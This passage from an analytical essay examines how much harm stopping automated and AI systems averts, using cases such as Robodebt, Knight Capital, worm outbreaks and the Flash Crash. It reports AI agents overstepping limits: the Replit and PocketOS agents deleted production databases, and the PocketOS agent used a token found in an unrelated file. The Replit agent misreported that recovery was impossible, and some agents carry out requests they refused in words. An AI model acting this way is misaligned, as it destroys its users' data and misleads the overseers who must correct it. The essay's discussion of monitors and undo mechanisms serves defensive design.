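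In July 2023, the royal commission into the scheme found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of this averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. In August 2018, an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in September 2019, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. Almost all of the delay came from deciding whether to stop, so a faster shutdown mechanism would not have reduced the harm.

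When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. That averages about A$34 million and 8,000 people a month from July 2015 to November 2019, though the scheme didn't run at an even pace. Stopping when the outside lawyers gave their advice would have averted roughly A$500 million in claims. The actual stop averted a much smaller proportion, with s at about 0.19 if the scheme would otherwise have lasted another year.

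### As long again

The four cases look like this when the average rate is carried forward to a natural end that seems defensible:

| Case | Average rate | Stopping time | Harm at the stop | Estimated harm averted | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | $10 million a minute | 45 minutes | $460 million | $150 million, if cut off after an hour | 0.25 |
| Citigroup, trader's cancellation | $3.5 million a minute | 14 minutes | $48 million | $70 million, if halted at 9:31 | 0.6 |
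| Grok on X, paywall | 200,000 images a day | 9 days | 1.8 million images | 390,000 to 780,000 images in five days | 0.17–0.28 |
| Robodebt | A$34 million a month | over 4 years | A$1.76 billion | A$400 million, if it had run another year | 0.19 |

The fastest system did not have the smallest share of its harm averted. Stopping Robodebt averted a smaller share than Citigroup's stop after 14 minutes, even though Robodebt moved slowly enough for lawyers to write several opinions about it.

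If harm grows steadily and stopping has no costs, a complete stop averts more than half of the total harm only if the system would otherwise have run for longer than it already had. This is easier to judge than exactly when the system would have stopped on its own. Citigroup's order probably would have run that long, since the bank's monitoring had failed and the algorithm was set to trade for the rest of the day. Robodebt would have had to survive another four years of legal challenges. It is far from obvious that anyone would have let Knight's system trade for another 45 minutes.

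A stop can be valuable even when s is low. Knight's s of 0.25 represents a saving of $150 million from disconnecting a machine.

### Where the savings run out

A late stop prevents little of the harm when most of it comes early, even if the system is still doing harm. Suppose the supplier-payment agent had paid its largest invoices first, so that the first 160 payments accounted for 90% of the money. The halt at 9:16 would still have prevented 60% of the wrong payments, but only 10% of the financial loss.

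The same stop can help one party and come too late for another. Citigroup's cancellation saved the bank at least tens of millions of dollars but probably did almost nothing for investors who sold while prices were briefly down. An index of continental European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the bank's first sale, and the fall lasted only a few minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the bank's selling. To the extent that the selling caused it, those investors had taken their losses before the trader noticed anything at 9:07.

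Accumulating harm can also be too small at any one moment to make anyone stop it. For example, a billing agent that overcharged 200,000 customers by 40 cents a month would take $4.8 million from them in five years. No customer would lose enough to complain, and the company would see nothing unusual on any given day. The critic's worry about superhuman speed doesn't apply here, because someone could stop the agent at any time in those five years, but nobody would see a reason to. Perez's finding that about 80% of the AI incidents he retained involved no stop suggests that a missing stop is a more common problem than a slow one.

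Robodebt's debts averaged about A$4,000 each, a significant sum for the people who received them. But an official could treat every complaint as a dispute about one person's earnings, and a thousand such disputes don't automatically lead anyone to ask whether to stop the system. An alarm set to a running total can catch harm that an alarm for large single events would miss. Citigroup's alerts for incoming orders applied only above $25 million, so a mistake spread over enough smaller orders would not have set them off. Knight had a running total in plain view, but nothing happened automatically when it passed the limit.

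Finally, limiting the total harm does not help those already harmed. When the harms are separate, an averted share of 0.6 means that 240 suppliers are spared and 160 are harmed, not that everyone suffers 60% less. Australia's government later agreed to refund the money it had collected under Robodebt, but neither the stop nor the refunds could help two young men who had killed themselves while facing debts under the scheme. The royal commission heard from their mothers.

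The images on X also outlasted the restrictions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible there on 15 January, and that images from deleted posts could still be opened through their direct addresses. On 5 January, a woman who had found a sexualised picture of herself posted a demand for its immediate deletion. The paywall introduced a few days later may have spared other women, but it did not remove her picture. Stopping the chatbot would not have removed it either, so she needed someone at X to take it down.

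## What can a stop do about a single irreversible action?

A stop can do nothing about a single irreversible action that has already happened. Total harm, H(t), is zero until the act, then jumps to its full value and stays there. If the payment agent empties the company's account in one transfer, a stop can save the money only if it comes before the transfer.

The harm from a single irreversible action begins with the action itself, so any late stop comes after harm has jumped to its final level. H(τ) already equals H(T), and the aftermath is the same with or without the stop. The averted share is therefore zero even if the reaction time is halved, and slightly negative if stopping itself does some harm.

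A stop can still limit the damage after an irreversible act if the agent would have gone on to further acts, if something detectable came before the act, or if the act takes time to have its effect. But people call many acts irreversible that are only hard to undo, and they blame or praise the stop button for results that depend on whether the act could be undone.

### Irreversible or only expensive?

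An act is irreversible if nobody can restore what it destroyed at any price. If somebody can, the harm is the cost of restoring it plus whatever people lose in the meantime. The same command can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. When an agent deletes a company's database, the company loses some hours or days if a copy exists elsewhere; otherwise it permanently loses whatever records staff can't piece together from emails and receipts.

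A backup helps only if it is somewhere the deletion doesn't reach. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in an incident that didn't involve AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* describes how Google's practice of keeping copies in more than one region didn't help, but UniSuper had backups outside Google Cloud. Its members still couldn't see their balances for a few weeks.

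A sent message is harder to classify. If an agent emails the wrong meeting time, a second email easily repairs the damage. If it emails a confidential salary list to the whole staff, the sender may be able to withdraw the message, but anyone who has read it will still know the figures.

A stop can't undo the disclosure of data either, though the owner can sometimes make the stolen copy useless. In October 2026, an intruder broke into Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the intruder obtained and decrypted some of the variables that customers had stored, in up to about 100,000 workspaces. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in such variables. Expelling the intruder ended the access but didn't retrieve the copies. Changing a stolen password makes the copy useless, but there is no similar fix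 for a stolen medical record.

Published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are like the medical record. A developer can take down the file, but people who have downloaded it keep a working model. Death is the clearest case of irreversible harm, since compensation may help the family but can't bring back the person who died.

### Two deletions that turned out to be recoverable

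In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. Lemkin had, in a sense, already ordered a stop, but the freeze evidently didn't cut off the agent's access to the database.

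Lemkin at first believed the agent when it told him that the data were lost, and Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying there was "no ability to rollback". Vanlightly, who writes about software, recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also covered database changes. The AI Incident Database's entry *SaaStr* records the agent's claim as incorrect and links it to a delay. After a deletion, then, people should check the backup system to see what can be recovered, because the agent may be wrong about that too. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and, SFist (2025) reports, announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback.

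PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it encountered a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and, with a single request, deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the live data.

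| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds |
| Within ten minutes | Crane publicly alerts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday morning | Customers arrive to collect cars from firms that have no record of their bookings |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | PocketOS has restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway cannot yet say whether it can recover the rest |
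| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

It is unclear from Crane's post whether the nine seconds include the search for the token. Either way, his ten minutes, though quick for a person, were more than sixty times as long as the deletion, so having a stop button would have made no difference.

Railway's backups restored the data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set any up. Crane believed the recent backups had been deleted because Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab adds that the agent's request made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. According to Tom's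 Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the recovery was apparently complete.

PocketOS's deletion was therefore hard but possible to reverse, though for about three days nobody at the company could be sure it was possible. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. How long that work lasted depended on how fast Railway could restore the data, not on how fast anyone could stop the agent.

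Another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same rescue on Railway's help forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command had wiped a business's bookings, customer data and financial records. A reply explained that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume, but not a command run inside a database on an intact volume. The customer had set up no backups and had to try to rebuild the records from the database's log of changes. The loss was much the same to the business as losing the volume, but whether it could get the records back depended on which layer of the system had received the command.

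Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. This may be a worse loss, and if nobody can recover the edit, it is a better example of an irreversible act than either of the famous database deletions.

### The next act

A stop after the first deletion can still prevent a second. Suppose that an agent can reach many customers' databases, none of them backed up, and that a fault makes it delete one at random moments, on average once an hour. Suppose too that one deletion doesn't make another more or less likely. If λ is the average rate and τ is the stopping time, counted as usual from the first deletion, the chance that no further deletion has happened by the halt is

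P(no further act by τ) = e^(−λτ)

The formula comes from cutting the time up to τ into n short intervals. Each has a chance of about λτ/n of containing a deletion, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − λτ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λτ) as the intervals shrink. At one deletion an hour, the chance of no further deletion is about 85% over ten minutes, 37% over an hour and 5% over three hours.

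The 5% understates the value of a slow stop. If nobody intervened during an eight-hour shift, the agent would delete nine databases on average, counting the first. A stop after three hours holds the average to four, an averted share of 0.56, and a stop after ten minutes raises the share to 0.87. Over many databases, a series of irreversible acts behaves like accumulating harm. Grok's images similarly added up by the day, although each was irreversible for the woman it showed.

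The assumption that deletions are independent is doubtful. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair it. A second deletion would then be most likely soon after the first, and the 85% estimate would be too optimistic. Running more copies of the agent also raises the rate of deletions. With ten faulty copies, each deleting one database an hour on average, the chance of no further deletion within ten minutes drops to 19%.

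This answer accepts the harm from the first act as the way people discover the problem. One customer loses a database, somebody notices, and the other customers keep theirs. When the first act is itself catastrophic, it does all the harm at once. If the agent can reach only one database, or if its first act kills everyone in the building, the stop has nobody left to protect, and the averted share of the harm is zero however long the agent would have carried on.

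The formula can give a reassuringly low chance of a second harmful act when the first is the one that matters. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each hour of doing something that bankrupts its owner, and that staff can always halt it within ten minutes of such an act. The chance of a second such act in those ten minutes is less than 0.02%. But the chance of at least one in a working year of 2,000 hours is about 86%, and staff can reduce it only by stopping the agent before the first act, not within ten minutes after it.

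### Warning signs before the act

The PocketOS agent had to find a token before it could delete anything. Software that paused any agent that opened credentials unrelated to its task might have saved the database, if the software acted within seconds.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tested whether the steps leading up to a harmful act can predict it. They ran Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks and rated the agent's state after each step. The rating combines the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert it into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that reads sensitive data and then sends an external email reaches "violated" and stays there, because the email can't be unsent.

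The researchers used 285 of the runs to estimate how likely an agent at each level was to move to each of the others in one step. Their model is a Markov chain, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current level. Applying the one-step chances five times gives the chance of a violation within five steps. In communication tasks, such as writing to clients, that chance was 85% for an agent starting at "mild" and 97% for one starting at "elevated". Dhodapkar and Pishori call such levels "points of no return", but the term describes a forecast, and pausing the agent before it sends an email would still keep that email from going out.

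When used as a monitor on the remaining 72 runs, the model caught 36 of the 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step on its own caught only 53% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe runs.

Much of this success may come from the mix of tasks. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 coding and system-administration runs. A cruder rule that flagged every communication or data-handling run at its first step would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs. It interrupts later than the crude rule would, which has some value to the user, but these results are little evidence that it can distinguish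 harmful runs from safe ones on the same type of task.

The ratings also depend on which tool the agent uses, not on what the agent does with it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that an agent could count as having leaked customers' details even if it removed them before emailing a summary. Nearly all the runs used one AI model, and all took place in simulated environments. The paper's conclusion that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation follows from how its mathematical model works, since agents can reach "violated" from every other level and can never leave it. The actual runs averaged about eight steps, and almost half ended without a violation.

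Before an act like the PocketOS deletion, the monitor would have had little evidence of danger. The agent was doing technical work, for which the model's estimate of the chance of a violation within five steps is below 5% from any level, based on six examples. Even a small chance can justify a pause, because stopping is worthwhile when p × D exceeds C. A pause that costs $50 of somebody's time is therefore worthwhile before a possible $1 million loss, even if the chance of that loss is only 0.01%. SafetyDrift estimates the chance of a violation but not its size, and counts a misdirected email the same as a wiped database, so whoever sets the alarm threshold has to supply the size.

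A warning of 3.7 steps may amount to only a few seconds, which is too short for a person to read an alert and find a button but long enough for software. Dhodapkar and Pishori's check takes less than a microsecond. The monitor can then hold the agent's next action until a person approves it, however long that takes.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" differently, to describe agents that refuse a harmful request in words but then partly carry it out. They often start with seemingly harmless steps, such as inspecting files, and go on to change things because the software around them doesn't treat the refusal as final. Developers could stop such an agent by making its refusal end the run, but this only works when the agent recognises the request as harmful. At PocketOS, nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent regarded it as a repair.

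### Acts that take effect later

Delaying an action's effect can prevent harm just as a warning beforehand can. If a deletion takes effect 48 hours after the request, the jump in H(t) also comes 48 hours later, and someone who notices within ten minutes has almost two days to cancel it. Engineers call this soft deletion. Railway already applied it to volumes that customers deleted through its website, but the agent had used the API, the interface that other programs use to send requests, which deleted volumes at once. If the API had also delayed deletions, Crane could have undone this one before Saturday's customers arrived, without noticing it any sooner. Abdelwahab says that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API that week, on the principle "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

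As with the payments waiting at the bank, halting the agent doesn't cancel a pending deletion, a queued email or an unsettled transfer, so someone has to cancel it separately. The delay must also be longer than people take to notice the mistake. Thirty seconds may be enough for a person who spots a typing error just after pressing "send", but it is far too short for an agent that sends messages while its owner is asleep. PocketOS noticed its data loss at once because its customers needed the data, but even 48 hours can be too short for data that people rarely use. If an archive of old contracts is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the deletion becomes final on Sunday afternoon, and nobody might open the archive until Monday.

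In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed building an undo function into the software that carries out an agent's requests. People could then check what an agent had done, which they argue is often easier than checking code it is about to run. GoEX provides two kinds of undo. With versioning, the software keeps the earlier state or holds a database change open until the user confirms it. This guarantees a return to the starting point but slows the database down, and other users may have to wait. With reversal, the software makes the change immediately and runs an opposite command if the user objects. Reversal is faster, but a language model may have to write the opposite command and can make mistakes. GoEX can first test the command and its opposite on a miniature copy of the database.

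For requests to outside services, GoEX keeps a table of commands and their opposites and records whether each reversal worked. Patil and colleagues admit that this offers no guarantee the first time, and describe their philosophy as letting the model "to be wrong at most once". One failed reversal is acceptable for a chat message but not for an act that could ruin the company. For acts that serious, developers would need to restrict the agent to commands whose reversals they have already checked, which GoEX also allows. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often undo succeeds in use.

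Some actions, such as the paper's example of sending an email, can't be undone. For these, GoEX falls back on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, limiting what the agent can reach. An agent that may read email but not send it can't email the salary list to anyone. Confinement reduces the damage a single action can do, however late the stop comes, but the limits have to be specific enough. GoEX decides which services an agent may use by looking for their names in the user's request. At PocketOS, a task that mentioned Railway would have passed that check. Preventing the deletion there required a token that couldn't delete volumes. Crane says he created the token the agent found only to manage web domains and didn't know it could do more.

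Somebody has to build these delays and limits before anything goes wrong. Perez looked at incidents where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, and found that for agentic systems, what was missing was mostly technical capacity. Delays also have drawbacks. A company that has published someone's home address by mistake wants the deletion to take effect immediately, and a two-day hold on 400 supplier payments would make some of them late.

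A delay protects only against deletions made through routes that have it, and customers may not know which routes do. In April 2026, Railway announced that all deletions now had a 48-hour delay. Two months later, on 18 June, a customer reported in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) that they had deleted a live project with a command-line tool while clearing out empty duplicates. The project's database held the settings and records of active online shops. Railway replied that deletions by command line or API took effect immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website. That contradicts the April announcement, at least for this kind of deletion. There were no backups, so the remaining hope was that Railway's storage system had not yet cleared the space where the data had been.

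## When does a cascade outrun the halt?

If an unpaid supplier can't pay its haulier, stopping the payment agent at 9:16 doesn't directly help the haulier. There are two ways to intervene in a cascade like this. A source stop halts the system that began the harm, and a spread stop breaks the connections that carry the harm from one person or system to the next. Revoking the agent's access to the payment system is a source stop. A bank loan to cover the unpaid suppliers' own bills for a week would be a spread stop, but the clerk with the button couldn't order it.

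Stopping the source can still help because it leaves fewer suppliers from which the harm can spread. How much it helps depends on how fast the harm spreads and how many others each affected supplier disrupts.

### How much a minute costs

Early in many cascades, the number affected doubles at regular intervals, because each newly affected unit starts spreading the harm too. If the doubling time is d, a delay multiplies the harm by

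2^(delay/d)

The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 shows how large this factor can be. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. A minute is about seven doublings, so a one-minute delay meant about 133 times as many infections. Their margin of error was one second either way, which puts the factor between 80 and 256. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so a one-minute delay meant only about 2% more infections.

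The doubling ends when the worm runs short of new machines. In the standard model of an epidemic, the infected share i grows at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

where β is ln 2 divided by the early doubling time. While i is small, the growth is almost purely exponential. As i approaches 1, most attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and growth stops. At Slammer's early rate, the model gives an infected share of 0.7% one minute before the halfway point and 99.3% one minute after it. A spread stop would therefore go from saving nearly everything to saving nearly nothing within two minutes. When the payment agent works through its invoices, by contrast, every minute of delay costs about the same.

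Slammer took somewhat longer than the model implies because its own traffic clogged the networks, but it still reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Stopping it at the source would have been useless almost from the start. If the worm began on one computer and its author had unplugged that computer after a minute, more than a hundred others would have kept spreading it.

Within an hour, many network operators had blocked the kind of traffic the worm used. Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every susceptible machine already had the worm. But blocking the traffic did reduce congestion, which was still causing harm. The infected machines were still sending out copies, at a peak of more than 55 million a second across the Internet, and this traffic did much of the damage. According to the same team's *Slammer Worm Dissection*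 (2003), the disruption included failures of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre and of part of a bank's cash-machine network.

The operators were also lucky that Slammer used a channel few essential services needed, so blocking it disrupted little. If the worm had used the channel that carries ordinary web traffic, the block could have done more harm than the worm. A quieter worm might have stopped sending copies after ten minutes and stayed hidden on 75,000 machines, leaving operators no flood of traffic to alert them or to block.

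### Will the cascade die out by itself?

Doubling time measures how fast a cascade grows, but whether the cascade dies out once its source has stopped depends on how many other units each affected unit affects, on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R, which is unrelated to the R for residual harm in the averted-share formula.

Suppose that N suppliers are unpaid when someone halts the agent, and none of them has yet missed a payment of its own. They will leave R × N other firms unpaid, those firms will leave R² × N unpaid, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total is finite:

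further harm = N × (R + R² + R³ + …) = N × R/(1 − R)

At an R of 0.5, the further harm equals the harm at the halt, so the total doubles. Here is the halt at 9:16 again, which left 160 suppliers unpaid instead of 400:

| R | Firms unpaid with the halt | Firms unpaid without it | Firms spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 400 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 320 | 800 | 480 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.9 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 2,400 |

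The averted share is 0.6 in every row because the cascade multiplies both totals by the same factor, 1/(1 − R). But the number of firms spared grows tenfold from the first row to the last, so a cascade that will die out on its own makes a source stop more valuable. If the critic means that spreading harm makes a late stop worthless, these cases are counterexamples.

A cascade outruns the halt when R is 1 or more, because the rounds don't shrink. It continues until it runs out of firms to affect or somebody interrupts the spread. Halting the agent at 160 suppliers instead of 400 then delays the damage but hardly changes how many firms it reaches, so the averted share falls towards zero.

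If the stop comes very early, the cascade may still die out by chance. Suppose R is 1.5 and the number of firms that each unpaid firm affects varies at random around that average. Some firms will then affect no others, and a cascade that starts from a single firm has about a 42% chance of dying out. The chance falls to 7% if it starts from three firms and to about one in 6,000 if it starts from ten. A source stop might therefore prevent a general crisis after the first or second missed payment, but it almost certainly could not after the tenth.

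R also depends on circumstances, and people can change it. A supplier with three months' cash in the bank doesn't pass missed payments on. A supplier paid after two days may have missed one payment of its own, while one paid after a month may have missed five.

### Blocking machines and blocking the worm

R depends on how quickly someone deals with each affected unit, which explains the results of *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues. They simulated a worm like Code Red to find out how fast a defence must react to contain it. The simulated Internet had 4.3 billion addresses, 360,000 of them belonging to vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. Reaction time was the time needed to detect an infection, inform everyone taking part in the defence, and activate the block.

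The researchers compared two defences. Under blacklisting, every machine refuses traffic from any machine known to have the worm, which is a source stop repeated for each infected machine. Under content filtering, every machine refuses the worm's code, whichever machine sends it, which is a spread stop. To hold infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after a day, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes and filtering within two hours.

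The 20 minutes follows from R. With 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses and ten attempts a second, an infected machine finds a new victim about once every 20 minutes. If everyone blocks it ten minutes after its infection, it infects half a machine on average, so R is 0.5 and the worm dies out. If blocking takes more than 20 minutes, R is above 1. Early in a cascade of this kind,

R = reaction time / average time between one victim and the next

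This limit does not apply to filtering, because defenders can learn from the first infection everything they need to block every later one. They have to act only once, and how much they save depends on how far the worm has spread by then.

Faster worms leave less time to respond. At 100 infection attempts a second, Moore and colleagues found that holding infections to 10% required blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, filtering had to start within two minutes. Early on, each machine infected with Slammer averaged about 4,000 attempts a second. If the worm had 75,000 vulnerable targets, each infected machine found a new one about every 14 seconds. Blocking machines one by one would have had to be faster than that, which no human administrator could have managed. The team that studied Slammer concluded that defences against such worms must be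 automatic.

These figures assume that every machine takes part in the defence. The simulations also included partial defences against the Code Red-like worm, again with filtering after two hours. With filters at the edges of customers' networks, covering three-quarters of the networks that make up the Internet, the worm still infected over a quarter of its targets. It infected fewer than 5% when the filters were at the 40 best-connected networks, which carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest of these alone lay on almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines.

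Filters at the 100 largest networks could not hold infections below 18% against a worm making 100 attempts a second, however quickly the filters reacted, because the worm kept spreading along the 0.3% of routes that bypassed them. A company that can stop its AI agent in a second has the same problem if the agent's errors can spread by a route the company doesn't control.

*Internet Quarantine* reports only simulated results, based on a map of the Internet from 2001. It assumes that something will detect the worm but doesn't propose how. To avoid overstating how well the defences work, it takes its reaction times from unlucky runs, in which the worm spread faster than in 95% of the others. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of its targets on average but 80% in an unlucky run. A company that plans for the average cascade will therefore be too slow to stop many real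 ones.

A defence can also slow a worm without identifying it. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to limit how often each machine may contact machines it hasn't contacted before, which could slow a worm up to tenfold without much affecting ordinary use. Infections would still grow exponentially, but if such a limit had slowed Slammer tenfold, a minute's delay would have multiplied them by 1.6 instead of 133.

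### The blackout that protective devices helped to spread

Automatic stops don't always limit a cascade. On 14 August 2003, power lines in northern Ohio touched untrimmed trees and shut off. The electricity they had carried moved to other lines, and as more lines failed, the rest began to overload. Protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when their readings indicate a fault, then shut off some of the overloaded lines. Each relay protected its own line but shifted its load to neighbouring lines. Eventually, much of the northeastern United States and Ontario had no power.

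Investigators concluded that a group of relays in Ohio and Michigan greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they did not cause it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have held for another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something below. Nobody can calculate exactly how long the lines would have lasted, but one did carry between 160% and 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes. Even 15 more minutes might have given operators time to recognise the problem and cut off some customers in Ohio.

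The operators had no such delay. Shortly after 16:10:38, the last major link running south of Lake Erie between northern Ohio and the east disconnected. Within about a second, the flow of power from Ontario into Michigan rose from about 300 megawatts to a peak of 3,700. Thousands of separate events followed, and the final phase of the blackout was over in less than two and a half minutes. Each failure used up spare capacity that might have absorbed the next one, so the cascade became faster and harder to stop. A fixed doubling time or a fixed R therefore doesn't describe it well.

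Power companies have a spread stop called load shedding. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and automatic equipment disconnects some customers to restore the balance. Around Cleveland, it cut off about 1,750 megawatts of demand, but that wasn't enough to stop the decline. But Modern Power Systems reports that some areas with enough generating capacity of their own, often combined with fast automatic load shedding, isolated themselves completely. Regions with a denser network of high-voltage lines absorbed the surges and kept the cascade from spreading further.

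Both the relays and the load shedding were automatic, so automation alone doesn't explain the difference. A relay reacts to readings from its own line, regardless of where the load will go. Load shedding reacts to frequency, which reflects the balance of supply and demand across the connected area, and it removes demand instead of shifting it to other lines. The customers it disconnects lose power immediately. In the averted-share formula, C is this small blackout, which the company accepts to avoid a larger one.

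### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a halt to the spread of the trouble steadied a market while the original source was still running. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* describes how US share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The trouble began when an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Heavy trading therefore made it sell faster, even as prices fell.

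Arbitragers, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from one market to another. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the futures regulator, says that they moved to other venues and that disruption was widespread within minutes. They bought E-Mini contracts while selling the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, according to the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a paper on high-frequency trading. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for the E-Mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

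At that moment, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and buying interest had grown. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-Mini began to recover, followed by SPY. The firm's algorithm had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by then, and it kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

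CME Group, which owns the exchange, points out that the E-Mini and the shares behind it had moved almost in tandem until the pause, after which the E-Mini stopped falling while the shares, which had no such mechanism, continued their steep decline. CME Group had an interest in crediting its own system, and much else was happening in this single event. But a separation at the second of the pause is better evidence that the pause helped than a recovery alone would be, since prices might have recovered without it.

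Buyers for many individual shares disappeared, and WatersTechnology reports trades at less than a penny and at as much as $100,000. A pause in the futures market couldn't bring those buyers back. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a volatile share, but Euromoney's *FX comment* describes an early hypothesis among regulators that it made matters worse. No other exchange used the mechanism, and much of the trading in the same shares took place elsewhere, so the selling could go around it, like the worm in *Internet Quarantine* when only some routes were blocked. The exchanges then proposed a market-wide rule that, according to the SEC, would pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved by more than 10% in the previous five.

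### Cascades among AI agents

There is much less evidence about how harm spreads from one AI agent to another. For example, one agent might enter a wrong account number in a shared list of suppliers, and other agents might copy it into their own records and act on it. Halting the first agent would leave the copies in place. Perez notes more generally that stopping an agentic system at one point may not stop its activity elsewhere.

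To calculate R, a company would need to know how often an agent with the wrong number misleads another and how long staff take to find and halt it. Suppose such an agent misleads another every 30 minutes on average. If staff halt each one in 15 minutes, R is 0.5 and the error dies out. If they take an hour, which OpenAI's combined limits for raising and then assessing an alert allow, R is 2. In the standard model with random contacts, a cascade with an R of 2 eventually reaches about 80% of the agents. If agents work faster, the 30 minutes shrinks and R rises in proportion, unless staff become faster too. The critic's comparison between machine speed and human reaction time is therefore appropriate here, although it was misleading for the payment agent with no fixed end.

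If the company runs all the agents itself, it has an advantage over the people who fought Slammer. It can halt every agent with a single command, or cut the connections between them, without first finding out which are affected. It loses this advantage when the error reaches another company's agents. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at every site where an agentic system can be halted, and emergency powers to order infrastructure operators to halt it. In the simulated Internet, too, halts worked best on the networks that carried everyone else's traffic.

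Filtering is likely to work less well for agents than it did in those simulations. Every copy of Slammer was the same, so one description was enough to block them all. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm keeps changing its code, each infected machine could require a separate description, making filtering no better than blacklisting. A filter could look for an account number, which stays the same when an agent copies it, but a mistaken belief, such as that a supplier has gone out of business, can be worded differently each time it passes from one agent to another.

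A short pause may also help less with agents than it did with the E-Mini. The five seconds helped because other traders were willing to buy. If a company pauses a group of agents and restarts them with the same false entry in their shared list, they will probably carry on where they left off. Somebody has to use the pause to correct the list, or at least to stop the agents from reading it.

Even a large incident may not provide the numbers needed to choose between these measures. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, some 700 of about 1,200 agents took part after finding a way to exchange messages, but those totals don't give a doubling time or an R, or show how many of the 700 joined because of a message. Agents built on similar models and given similar tasks may each arrive at the same bad idea independently. Cutting the connections will contain an idea that spreads through messages,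 but it will do little if the agents reach the idea separately, in which case the company has to halt them all.

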